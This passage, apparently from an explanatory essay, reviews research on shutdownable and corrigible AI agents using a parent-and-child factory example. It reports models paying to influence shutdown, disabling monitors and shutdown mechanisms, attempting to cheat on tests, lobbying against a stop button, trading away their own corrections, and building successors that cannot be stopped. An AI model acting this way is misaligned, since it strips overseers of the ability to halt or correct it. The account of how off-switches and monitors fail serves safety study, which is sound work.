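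In one set of experiments, neural-network agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button that delayed shutdown. Neutrality was scored from 0, for always choosing the same episode length, to 1, for an even split between lengths. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0, while those trained with the new method scored about 0.75 on grids they had not seen. Surprisingly, the new method's agents also collected more of the coins available for their chosen length, 74% compared with 67% or 64% for ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

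The language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards. They trained on 2,048 written scenarios, such as drafting a policy memo, in which they could keep the default shutdown time or ask for a later one. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run with probability 99.5% and Llama with probability 78.9%. After training, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50%, and the models almost never chose worse work over better work when the run length was the same.

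The more telling test gave the models a choice they had not seen in training. In one scenario, a model writes a speech for a mayor and has a 60% chance of being shut down early. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the time this takes lowers the scores to 3 and 8. A simple maximiser would make this trade because it raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, but a neutral agent would not. The table shows the results over 500 such scenarios.

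| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Scenarios in which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

This is generalisation, because the models had been trained only to vary the length of their runs, not to refuse these trades. But neutrality requires the probability of accepting to be zero, and a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still accept about a quarter of the time. A parent could have the child always take its most likely option, though that would undo the random choice between lengths that the training teaches.

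*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports tests of what the models had learned. Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts, and favoured influencing shutdown when this improved its score at every run length. Llama became reluctant to do so even then, so it may have learned to avoid the subject of shutdown instead of learning neutrality. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could extend its run by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

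All the language models chose from a list of labelled options, and none had an actual switch to disable. A parent would do better to test its child while the child does real tasks. One possible starting point is *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recorded runs of an agent into tests of whether the agent stops when told.

The method would suit a parent because the parent doesn't have to decide what counts as tampering. It has to give the child visible ways to lengthen or shorten its run, record how long each run lasts, and reduce the reward when the child repeats a run length. Cullen and colleagues expect neutrality to be easier to instil than good values for this reason, but they have not yet compared the two.

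### Two parts with a veto each

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* also gives up a single ranking, by dividing the child into two parts. The running part cares about the factory's output and is sure that the button won't be pressed, while the halting part cares about a clean halt and is sure that it will be. The child does nothing unless there is a plan that both parts prefer to doing nothing.

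Suppose the child acts twice, and the parent decides between the two steps whether to press. At the first step, the child considers building the furnace program from the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.01 for connecting it to the switch. The halting part scores 5 for a clean halt. The child could satisfy this part by doing nothing forever, so the parent also gives the part 1 for accepting any other plan.

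| First step | Running part, assuming no press | Halting part, assuming a press |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 5 |
| Build a furnace program with a switch | 9.99 | 6 |
| Build a furnace program without a switch | 10 | 1 |
| Build a furnace program that halts at once | 0 | 6 |

The halting part vetoes the program without a switch, because it is sure that the parent will press and that the furnaces won't stop. The running part vetoes the program that halts at once. Only the program with a working switch is better for both parts than doing nothing. At the second step, the child carries out the plan both parts accepted, running if the parent doesn't press and halting if the parent does. A compensated child would have left the furnaces unconnected to save the 0.01.

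Both parts also have reason to keep the line to the parent working. The running part wants to prevent a false signal from halting the factory, and the halting part wants the real signal to get through. One commenter argued that the parts would copy themselves onto new machines without copying the line, since each is sure that the signal will arrive. An author of the proposal replied that each part is sure about the button but not about the signal, so both want the signal to be accurate. The parent therefore has to make each part certain about the button and not about the signal that reaches it, or the commenter is right.

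### What the two parts will agree to

The parts are safe from the trader who swaps long runs for short ones, because the child moves only when both parts gain. But each part ignores what causes a press, so a trader can sell the child a bet on the connection between the parent's alarm and the switch. In the running example, the alarm sounds for 12.5% of children, and the parent presses the switch if and only if it sounds. Suppose both parts care about money and a trader offers the bet in the last column.

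| Event | Running part's probability | Halting part's probability | True probability | Child receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm silent, no press | 87.5% | 0% | 87.5% | −1 |
| Alarm sounds, no press | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Alarm silent, press | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 1 |
| Alarm sounds, press | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | −5 |

The running part expects to gain about 0.38 and the halting part 0.25, so both agree, but the child always loses either 1 or 5. A coauthor of the proposal suggested adding a third part that has accurate beliefs and whose only goal is to make money on bets within the child. This would correct the child's odds, but the coauthor couldn't say whether it would also give the child a reason to influence the button.

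Another objection is that the halting part may veto profitable investments. Suppose the factory can spend 1 this month to earn 10 in each later month. The halting part is certain that the parent will press the button before the money comes in, so it vetoes the investment if it cares about money. The paper's answer is that the two parts can value different things, and a halting part that cares only about a clean halt won't object.

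But a halting part that ignores money will also allow the bet that costs the child 1,000 if the parent halts it, which the running part would readily accept. To prevent this, the parent would have to give the halting part a goal that counts debts left over after a halt but not ordinary spending. If that goal also counts physical damage, the halting part will require the safety valve that a compensated child wouldn't buy.

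The most serious problem is that the parts might agree to take away the parent's control. Suppose the furnaces are already hot, so doing nothing is bad for both parts, and staying ready both to run and to halt takes a lot of resources. The parts could save those resources by tossing a coin and permanently fixing the child's signal at "run" or "halt" according to the result.

| Plan | Running part | Halting part |
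|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 2 |
| Stay ready for either | 4 | 4 |
| Fix the signal at "run" | 10 | 0 |
| Fix the signal at "halt" | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a coin and fix the signal | 5 | 5 |

Each part would veto fixing the signal against it, but both prefer the coin toss to staying ready. After the toss, the parent's press has no effect. The parent can prevent this deal by making it easy for the child to stay stoppable, or by making the default good enough that one part vetoes the toss. If doing nothing were worth 6 to the halting part, it would veto the toss, but it would also veto staying ready.

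A commenter noted more generally that the combined child may prefer a lottery between the switch's two states to either state for certain, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. One author thought this less clear, because the parts bargain over many things at once and a concession on another issue could outweigh the lottery. On this view, the two parts may act like a single expected-utility maximiser whose probabilities reflect bargaining power instead of evidence.

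The parent would therefore have to design the bargaining too, because a veto alone doesn't determine how the parts settle. Either part can threaten to veto everything unless it gets a larger share. A longer run makes bargaining harder, because the natural extension has one part for each time the parent might press, plus one for no press. A month of daily decisions needs about 31 parts. If each independently vetoed 5% of plans, about 80% of plans would face at least one veto. Parts that expect a press on neighbouring days should usually agree, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody has shown by how much.

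### Five goals in strict order

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the child's single goal with five separate ones. With the parent as overseer, and the most important first, they are:

1. Defer to the parent's commands.
2. Preserve the parent's access to the switch.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Keep side effects small.
5. Do the task.

A lower goal matters only when the options are equal on every goal above it. If the parent orders the child to disconnect the switch for repairs, the child obeys, because deference ranks above access. If the child could meet the factory's target by buying every supplier in the region, it doesn't, because keeping side effects small ranks above output. Nayebi measures side effects by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

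In practice the design adds the five scores together and gives the higher goals much larger weights. This works only if the task score is limited, since a large enough task score would otherwise outweigh the penalty for disobedience. Suppose the factory can add at most 10 points and disobeying an order subtracts 1,000. The child then can't raise its total by disobeying, however much the factory produces.

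Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, where an AI that shares a person's goal may still bypass the switch. The ranking prevents this but lowers the average payoff. The assistant that handles files would always wait for the user's answer, which gives an average payoff of 1 instead of the 1.75 possible under the best joint plan.

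Because the weighted goals add up to one score, this child's preferences are complete. The trader who exploits gaps can't profit from it, but the child has to escape Thornley's theorems in another way. It does so by disliking tampering for its own sake, an approach that Thornley thought might prove too weak or too narrow. A strict order keeps this from being too weak, because the dislike then outweighs any opportunity the task can offer. But if the goal of preserving access doesn't count a decoy switch as tampering, the dislike is still too narrow, and its enormous weight makes no difference.

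Because the weights are so large, the child will also hand over the factory's whole output to anyone who credibly threatens to cut its line to the parent. It can waste resources even without a threat. With the weights above, it would sacrifice a full run worth 10 to reduce its chance of disobeying by one percentage point. Unless it has a threshold below which it ignores the risk of disobeying, it might never start the factory, much like the agent that keeps checking whether it can still halt.

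Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. The extended guarantee allows for some error in learning each goal and for slightly suboptimal planning. If both shortfalls are small enough, the probability that the agent violates any of the safety requirements stays below a known limit, and people still benefit overall. For the factory program, building an unstoppable furnace program must therefore count as a loss under one of the higher goals. Whether the furnace program's own creations stay stoppable is a separate question about long lines of successors.

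A "small" learning error can still include a serious mistake, because the theorem averages squared errors. A child that misjudges deference by 10 points in one situation out of 10,000, and in no others, has an average squared error of only 0.01. That one situation might be the moment when the parent presses. A child that searches hard for high scores may also seek out situations in which its learned goals give too high a score. An AI parent can reduce this error for the simplest goal, halting when a certain signal arrives, because that rule takes only a few lines of code. Goals about truthfulness and side effects are harder to write down, because they require a model of what the parent believes and of how the world works.

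### Checking a child after someone has changed it

The guarantee also assumes that the five goals stay in place. An intruder could alter the child, or the child could alter itself, and the parent would then want to test whether the new version is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no test can determine this for every possible agent.

The proof relies on the halting problem: no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. For any program, one can build a factory agent that runs it in the background, one step at a time. The agent obeys the parent perfectly unless and until the background program finishes, then disables the switch. A test that could always determine whether such an agent will ever disable its switch could therefore also determine whether any given program will finish, which is impossible.

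Like the earlier result about gates that vet new programs, this one doesn't prevent a parent from recognising many safe children. The impossibility applies only when there is no limit on the number of steps, so the parent can also ask whether a child is safe for a limited number. Nayebi shows that a randomised test can certify this in a reasonable amount of time. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets someone else verify the result without seeing the agent's code. People who oversee the parent could use this to confirm that it had tested its child.

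A randomised test leaves some room for error. If a parent simulates 3,000 independent months of the factory and finds no violation, it can be about 95% confident that the chance of a violation in any such month is below 0.1%. This holds for real months only if the simulated ones resemble them. An intruder who knew how the parent ran its simulations could also write a child that behaved well in all of them. The certificate covers only the period the parent tested, so the parent must renew it for as long as the child runs.

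## Whether the override survives in the child's own successors

Suppose the parent has tested the child that runs the factory and has good evidence that it will halt on command. That evidence doesn't cover the programs the child writes, and it will write many to run the factory. If one of them controls the furnaces and isn't connected to the killswitch, the furnaces can keep burning even if the child halts as soon as the parent presses the switch.

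A child that would never resist its own switch can still have reasons to build a helper that the parent cannot override, as the compensated child did to save 0.01. The parent will also halt some helpers by mistake, so a helper it cannot halt serves the child's ordinary goal better. The design with two vetoes and Nayebi's ranked goals both give the child a reason to connect the furnaces. But the furnace program may also write programs, and the same question then arises for those.

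### A second assembly line

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020), Holtman tested several agent designs in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory can predict everything that will happen. In each time step, it builds either ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car scores 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always scores 1. People will press the button at the end of the sixth step unless the agent intervenes. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

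Without a correction, the agent lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman adds a causal correction that makes up for what the agent loses when the button is pressed, and the agent stops lobbying.

Holtman next lets the agent pause production to build a second line, which makes only petrol cars and has its own program. Two programs are available at the same cost. One stops when the agent sends it a signal, and the other never stops.

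| Version of the agent | Program it chooses for the second line | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | For a later press |
| Full correction | Either one | None |
| Full correction and a penalty | Stoppable | None |
| 90% of the correction | Stoppable | For a later press, but less |

The agent with the full correction is indifferent between the two programs because they build the same cars if there is no press, and, like any compensated child, it ignores what happens after one. After a press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points per step, twice what the agent earns from electric cars.

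The penalty removes this indifference. The agent loses 10,000 points in any step where a hypothetical agent that switched to the after-press scores at that moment would expect a total below 5. With an unstoppable line, the hypothetical agent would lose 10 points a step for as long as the factory ran, so the penalty applies. With a stoppable line, it would lose points only until the signal arrived. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press, so the agent has no reason to lobby.

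Giving the agent only 90% of the correction leaves it with a small stake in what happens after a press, as Armstrong and O'Rourke had suggested, and that stake is enough to make it choose the stoppable program. But the agent also loses a tenth of what the press takes away, so it gives up two cars to lobby and moves the press from the sixth step to the eighth. A factory program with the same stake might send its parent overly optimistic reports.

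### Helpers that the penalty misses

If the second line builds only petrol engines, none of these agents has a reason to make the engine program stoppable, because Holtman's scores are based on finished cars. The penalty protects the override only where an unstoppable helper would disrupt something the scores measure.

Holtman could have the scores penalise any unstoppable helper directly, but he would have to define "helper created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. He gives the example of a hobby club that the agent founds and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. After a press of the stop button, the agent should presumably end the subsidy. It's less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it should stop the members from starting another with their own money. He suggests borrowing boundaries from property rights, so that stopping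 applies only to what the agent owns.

Holtman claims that his agent meets all five requirements of 2015, but for successors he relies on an assumption. An agent that isn't sure what it will need next has reason to build helpers that it can stop and redirect, and Holtman assumes that this reason will be strong enough. It probably would lead the factory program to keep control of its furnaces. But then only the child could turn the furnaces off, and if the parent halted the child before it passed on the command, nobody could stop them. The parent needs the child's helpers either to obey the parent too or to shut down when the child does.

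Holtman's remaining suggestion is to make components with a built-in stop function always the cheapest, so that an agent will use them even if it doesn't care about the stop function. This suits an AI parent better than human society, because the parent can give the child a library for writing programs in which every program already listens to the killswitch. A compensated child would not spend 0.01 to disconnect its furnaces from the killswitch, just as it would not spend 0.01 to connect them.

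A child can also produce a successor by rewriting itself. Like most agents, Holtman's has reason to protect its goal, including the correction, but a large enough reward for deleting the correction outweighs this reason. In one simulation, a magical cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its new version starts to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change of goal, the cat has to offer about 5,000 cars before the agent accepts. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to defending its goal against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites.

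### Making a correctable helper worth as much as any other

Holtman's penalty makes the child lose by building an unstoppable helper. Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* also removes most of what the child would gain from one. The basic version concerns only the child itself, and turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. For each action, calculate the total score the child expects if it takes that action and then continues to pursue its ordinary goal.
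2. With every action, let the child also choose whether to accept or refuse an update from the parent, which may be a new goal or an order to halt. Refusing is free, so the child has no reason to spend anything on other ways to avoid updates.
3. Reward the child as soon as it has chosen. The reward is the total that the child would expect if it refused updates, even if it has chosen to accept them.
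4. Add a small bonus if it has chosen to accept.

The child's reward for an action is therefore

expected total from the action if the child refuses updates + bonus if it accepts them

The child must also care only about its present reward, not rewards for later choices. Those choices still matter to it indirectly, because the expected total includes the ordinary goal's future score.

Suppose a factory program is sound and has an expected utility of 10 if it can't be halted. The parent halts it by mistake one time in twenty, and jamming the line to the parent reduces the program's utility by 0.1. The table uses a bonus of 0.01.

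| Choice | Ordinary goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory and refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Run the factory and accept updates | 9.5 | 10.01 |
| Jam the line and refuse updates | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Jam the line and accept updates | 9.9 | 9.91 |

With the ordinary goal, the child refuses to halt. If the parent removes the option to refuse, the child jams the line instead. With the transformed goal, it runs the factory and accepts the order to halt. It gains nothing by provoking the order, because it gets the bonus for choosing to accept whether or not an order comes.

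Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value keeping the goal for its own sake. The proof also shows that the child does as well by its ordinary goal as it would have without the transformation, at least until the parent sends an update. This second result requires the same action to have the same effects on the world whichever of the two goals the child has, although the chance that the child's goal changes may differ. An AI parent that reads its child's code could easily break this condition by trusting one child more than another. Hudson expects such differences to favour the transformed goal, since people are likely to cooperate more with an agent that accepts correction.

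The recursive version applies to the child's descendants. Suppose a furnace program adds 2 to the factory's output, and the parent will halt one in eight such programs. Under the child's ordinary goal, connecting the furnaces to the switch then loses an average of 0.25 from halts, plus 0.01 for the connection itself. Hudson removes the larger loss by letting the child refuse updates on behalf of all its descendants, and by calculating its reward as if it had refused them. On that assumption, no halt takes effect, so a correctable furnace program produces as much as any other.

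The 0.01 remains, so Hudson starts from a goal that subtracts a penalty whenever the child creates an agent that isn't recursively corrigible, meaning one that resists updates or would build agents that do. The penalty is larger than the whole range of scores the child could otherwise get, so no saving can justify creating such an agent. Applying the four steps to this penalised goal gives the child's final reward. The furnace program must have the same kind of goal, so it has the same reason to connect the programs it writes.

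Hudson proves that, under the same condition, the recursive version also does not reduce performance before an update. But Hudson measures performance by the penalised goal, which already heavily penalises unconnected furnaces. The child still loses 0.01 on the ordinary goal by connecting them, and might lose much more if correctable helpers were hard to build.

The proof also assumes that the parent has a complete list of the actions that create agents of the forbidden kind. Hudson leaves a full definition to others and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not cover the child writing a furnace program line by line. Holtman's penalty needs no such list, because it depends only on the expected score, but it misses helpers such as the engine program.

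The design adds a risk, because the parent has to give the child a working way to refuse commands sent to any of its descendants, and then rely on the child never to use it. If the child learns its goal imperfectly, it could use this ability to put all of its descendants beyond the parent's control.

### What the transformed agents did

Hudson tested the basic version on small neural networks that had to reach a target on a grid. On the way they crossed two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting them down. One tile's shutdown came through the approved channel, and the agents could refuse it. They couldn't refuse the other tile's shutdown, but they could disable either tile by pushing a button. Hudson wanted them to disable the unapproved tile and accept a shutdown from the approved one. The table shows how often they accepted the approved shutdown, over 64 training runs of each setup.

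| Training | Both tiles active | Only the approved tile active |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goal | 6% | 8% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 8% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 9% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 2% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 92% |

The approved tile sent its signal only nine times in ten, so the transformed agents accepted almost every shutdown they could. When that tile was off, they reached the target every time. The agents that couldn't refuse shutdown show the risk of relying on forced obedience. They pushed the button that disabled the approved tile in 63% of runs with both tiles active, and in 80% with only the approved one active.

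In a second experiment, agents gathered fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger an update that made them avoid unripe fruit from then on. On grids with plenty of fruit, ordinary agents refused about 95% of these updates, while transformed agents accepted about 98%. Agents given a large reward for accepting updates accepted 96% on these grids, but they often passed over ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit, because an update would earn them the reward.

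Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The models were told that they could disable the monitor, and they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases, because the transformation leaves the underlying goal unchanged.

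None of these agents could build another agent, so only the theorem supports the recursive version so far. A real child would test the theorem's list of forbidden actions harder than any other part of it.

### Helpers that run side by side

A child will usually build several helpers, and even if the parent finds that each is willing to wait for approval, they may not all wait when they run together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows this by extending the off-switch game to several agents, each of which can act immediately, wait for its overseer or switch itself off.

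In their example, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. In each cell of the table, the first number is system A's payoff and the second is system B's.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A prefers to wait, because it gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting. If both systems are running and both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by changing its choice. If both act, each gets only 3, but again neither gains by changing its choice, because a system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Each system therefore waits only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will wait.

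This failure can occur without rivalry. Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that receive the same payoff but are unsure what it will be. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, any number of agents that defer when alone also defer together. Otherwise, deference can fail.

In one example, each of two agents thinks its action is worth 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Given how often the overseer makes mistakes, a lone agent waits for the overseer if this average is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent that expects the other to act values its own action at 0.55 and acts without asking.

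In a factory, the value of two helpers' actions together rarely equals the sum of their separate values. A hot furnace is worth more when the machines are ready for the metal, so a furnace program that expects the scheduling program to start may start too. The parent should therefore test helpers together, or reward each one for its own output so that the values roughly add up. Agrawal and colleagues suggest making values approximately additive or rewarding deference directly. Their analysis covers two agents that choose at the same moment and never learn from experience. They leave open what happens when agents can communicate or when one gives orders to another, as a child does with its helpers.

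### A hundred generations

Even if each generation passes on the switch very reliably, a line of successors will eventually lose it if nobody repairs the failures. Suppose each generation passes a working switch to the next with probability 0.99. About half the lines still have it after 69 generations, and about 37% (0.99^100) after 100. The 0.99 figure is invented, like the other numbers in the running example.

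Repair changes the long-run result. Suppose that in each generation 1% of working switches fail and 9% of missing ones reappear, because an agent notices the fault and fixes it. If s is the share of lines with a working switch, the share in the next generation is

0.99s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.09 + 0.9s

The share settles at s = 0.9. A line that starts with no switch has a 59% chance of having one after ten generations, so the starting point matters less with each generation. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of repair to loss. If agents repaired 1% of missing switches instead of 9%, the share would settle at 50%.

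With the running example's numbers, and 0.2 deducted for the switch in every generation, the parent's average gain per descendant is about 3.0 when 90% of switches work and about 1.1 when 37% do.

The model understates the risk to the parent because it follows single lines of descent, whereas a child may have many descendants. If every agent builds two more, the tenth generation alone has 1,024 agents. At a loss rate of 1% per generation, about 98 of them have no working switch, and one unstoppable agent may be enough to do the damage the parent fears.

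The model also leaves out the effect of using the switch. Suppose that in each generation the parent halts one in eight of the agents it can halt, before they build successors, and doesn't replace them. The agents it can't halt all go on to build more. Without repair, fewer than half of the lines still running after 20 generations would have a switch, compared with 82% in the simple model. The more agents the parent halts, the faster the share without a switch grows.

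### Whether nearly corrigible agents repair their successors

Researchers disagree about how much an AI will correct its own flaws when it builds successors. The best-known optimistic argument comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Jeremy Gillen quotes and then disputes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Christiano argues that an agent that only roughly knows its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve, so it prefers to build successors that share those preferences more exactly. He calls this a basin of attraction because any agent that starts close enough to the right preferences should move towards them. He compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, rather than on a balance beam where any slip is fatal.

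Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, relies on a similar basin. Under his proposal, *corrigibility as a singular target*, developers would train an AI whose only aim is to keep the person or group in charge informed and in control. Such an AI would not protect its goal from change, so even a slightly faulty version should help its makers correct it. Christiano's agents improve their successors on their own initiative, but Harms counts on the makers to do much of the repair, so the repair rate depends on how often they check the AI and how much they notice.

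In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, Harms defends corrigibility only as the least bad aim for companies that insist on building superintelligence. He thinks they shouldn't build it, and that an attempt to make it corrigible would fail. He compares the benefit of his proposal to having five problems left to solve instead of six. Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that developers can reach it by finding and patching faults one by one.

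Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders can find and fix leaks and poor handling on the lake, but after that they learn nothing more from the tests. They still have to work out from theory how strong the waves will be and how fast the bolts will rust. An AI faces the equivalent of that storm after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives.

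Patching may even hide a fault. The easiest way to stop a trained system from misbehaving is to train it against examples of the misbehaviour. This may remove the cause or only teach the system to pass the test, and its makers can't easily tell which has happened. In one of Gillen's examples of faults that might survive, an agent consults an imagined overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more than it does. A young factory program with this fault would defer to its parent in every test, but would stop deferring once it knew more about the factory than the parent did.

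The model can represent such faults by splitting the losses into two kinds. Suppose that in each generation 0.9% of working switches fail in ways that tests reveal, and agents repair 9% of these failures as before. Another 0.1% fail in ways that no test reveals, and nobody repairs them. After 100 generations, 83% of lines still have a working switch, only slightly worse than the 90% above. After 1,000 generations the share is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Repair therefore keeps the share above zero in the long run only if it reaches every kind of failure.

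Even this is more optimistic than Gillen's picture, because the model assumes that failures are independent. If the first child has a hidden fault and all its descendants copy its code, they may all stop deferring under the same change in conditions. Even with a 90% share across many separate factories, a parent with one factory might then lose control of every agent in it at once.

A commenter on Gillen's post asked why an AI couldn't start to notice a change in itself and report it before the change took hold. Gillen accepted that this could happen, but said most of the faults he had in mind would appear suddenly, because someone who sees that a habit works against their aims usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter replied that people often take years to abandon such habits, and that many who lose their religion do so in stages. Gillen conceded that this was a decent comparison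 and that an overseer might sometimes catch the process in time, but he expected an AI able to redesign itself to change faster than people do.

Another commenter wondered whether the argument assumes that the AI isn't corrigible underneath. Gillen replied that this is closer to his conclusion than to an assumption. Many different motives would produce the same good behaviour in every available test, and training doesn't determine which one the AI ends up with.

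A third reply was that if a capable AI knows it is uncertain about its overseer's interests, it will take over more of the repair work as it improves, so repairs can continue beyond the limits of human ability. Gillen answered with the problem of fully updated deference, discussed earlier, in which an agent that has learned enough no longer sees a reason to accept correction. He also doubts that the AI could foresee its own faults much better than its makers, because it too would be guessing about conditions it hasn't yet met.

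Gillen also considers a slower method, in which developers keep testing and retraining the AI throughout the dangerous changes. He expects this to help little, because a capable AI would know when it was being tested. He agrees that better tools for reading an AI's internals improve the odds somewhat, but thinks the improvement soon levels off.

Gillen concludes that the iterative approach is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining many possible faults and judging how plausible each is, and he admits that this could exaggerate the risk, since imagining more faults raises the estimate. No experiment has measured either the repair rate that Christiano and Harms hope for or the rate of hidden faults that Gillen fears. But his argument does show that a high repair rate in tests is weak evidence about the faults that tests miss.

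How strongly the argument applies to an AI parent depends on how it made the child. Gillen would be more hopeful about a design in which the developer could read the AI's beliefs and desires and confirm that it really held them. A parent that writes the child's goal as explicit code already has part of this, and can check in each generation that the lines about the switch are still there. A parent that trains its child by trial and error is in the same position as Gillen's shipbuilders.

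If the parent can't establish that repair works, it can limit the number of generations. With a loss rate of 1% and no repair, about 90% of lines still have the switch after ten generations, the same share as with the 9% repair rate in the long run. But each generation has to pass the limit on to the next, so the parent would do better to enforce it from outside, for instance by controlling the computers on which new agents can run.

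## What happens to the override when the parent goes wrong

The calculations so far assumed a healthy parent, which presses on 80% of flawed children and 5% of sound ones. But conditions may have changed since it built the child. *Parent decay* is any change after that point that makes the parent's presses a worse guide to whether the child should stop, and q is the probability that the parent has decayed by the time the switch matters. A healthy parent gains 3.35 from the switch, so the average gain is

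(1 − q) × 3.35 + q × (gain with a decayed parent)

A parent whose goal has changed may approve of everything it does, so all values here are measured by the goal it had when it built the child.

### Ways for a parent to fail

The parent may crash or lose its connection to the child, and never press the switch again. The switch is then useless, but the parent loses only the 0.2 it put into the switch. The switch is still worth building unless the chance of such silence exceeds about 94%. Silence is more dangerous if the parent built the child only because it could halt the child. A child with a 40% chance of a flaw is worth 1.5 if the parent can use the switch and −14.2 if the parent is silent, so the parent shouldn't build the child if the chance of silence is above about 10%.

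A parent might also press the switch at random. If it halts half of all children this way, the switch leaves it 2.2 worse off, as before, and the limit for q is about 60%.

A parent whose goal has drifted can do worse than random, because it may take sound children for flawed ones and flawed ones for sound. Suppose it halts 90% of sound children and no flawed ones:

- Damage prevented: 0.1 × 0 × 50 = 0
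- Value lost by halting sound children: 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1
- Cost of the switch: 0.2
- Gain: 0 − 8.1 − 0.2 = −8.3

The switch's expected benefit equals its expected harm when (1 − q) × 3.35 = q × 8.3, which gives q = 3.35 ÷ 11.65, or about 29%. If the chance that the parent has drifted this far is higher than that, the parent should leave the switch out.

Someone else may also capture the parent, for instance by altering its code or stealing the key that it signs its commands with. If the parent has only a killswitch, the captor can at worst halt every sound child and spare every flawed one, which lowers the limit slightly, to about 27%. A full override gives the captor much more to work with. Suppose the captor steers every child, sound or flawed, into the loss of 50:

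- Value of the child without an override: 4
- Value with a captured override: −50
- Cost of the override: 0.2
- Gain: −50 − 4 − 0.2 = −54.2

The break-even point is now q = 3.35 ÷ 57.55, or about 6%. This slightly understates the full override's value, since a healthy parent could use it to repair the flawed children it catches and restart the sound ones it halts by mistake. If all of these children then earned 10, the healthy parent's gain would rise to 4.6, but the break-even point would rise only to about 8%. A parent that has gone wrong can use a full override to do as much damage as the child is capable of, whereas a killswitch lets it destroy only what the child would have earned, as long as halting itself does no damage.

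| State of the parent | Presses on flawed children | Presses on sound children | Gain from the override | Highest q at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | 5% | 3.35 | – |
| Silent | 0% | 0% | −0.2 | 94% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | −2.2 | 60% |
| Drifted | 0% | 90% | −8.3 | 29% |
| Captured, with a full override | Steers all into damage | Steers all into damage | −54.2 | 6% |

A parent that was flawed from the start doesn't fit the table, because nothing about it has changed. It may write its own flaw into the child and then fail to notice it there. If half of all flaws were inherited this way and the parent caught none of them, its catch rate would fall from 80% to 40% and its gain from 3.35 to 1.35. The switch would still produce a net gain until about 84% of flaws were inherited. But the parent couldn't calculate this itself, because it doesn't know that the flaw is a flaw.

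### Whether software decays

An AI parent's decisions about when to override its child can get worse even if its hardware never fails and its program never changes, because the child changes. An alarm tuned to the child's first month may miss the faults of a child that has learned for a year. To keep up, the parent has to learn as well, and learning can change when it uses the override.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for changes of this kind in agents that improve themselves. Every model in the study that had trained on tasks it set itself, such as coding problems, did worse on safety tests afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps. An agent that operated a computer avoided phishing websites before it trained itself, but not afterwards.

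Memory can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. In another experiment, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and kept notes on what had succeeded. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When it could see the notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

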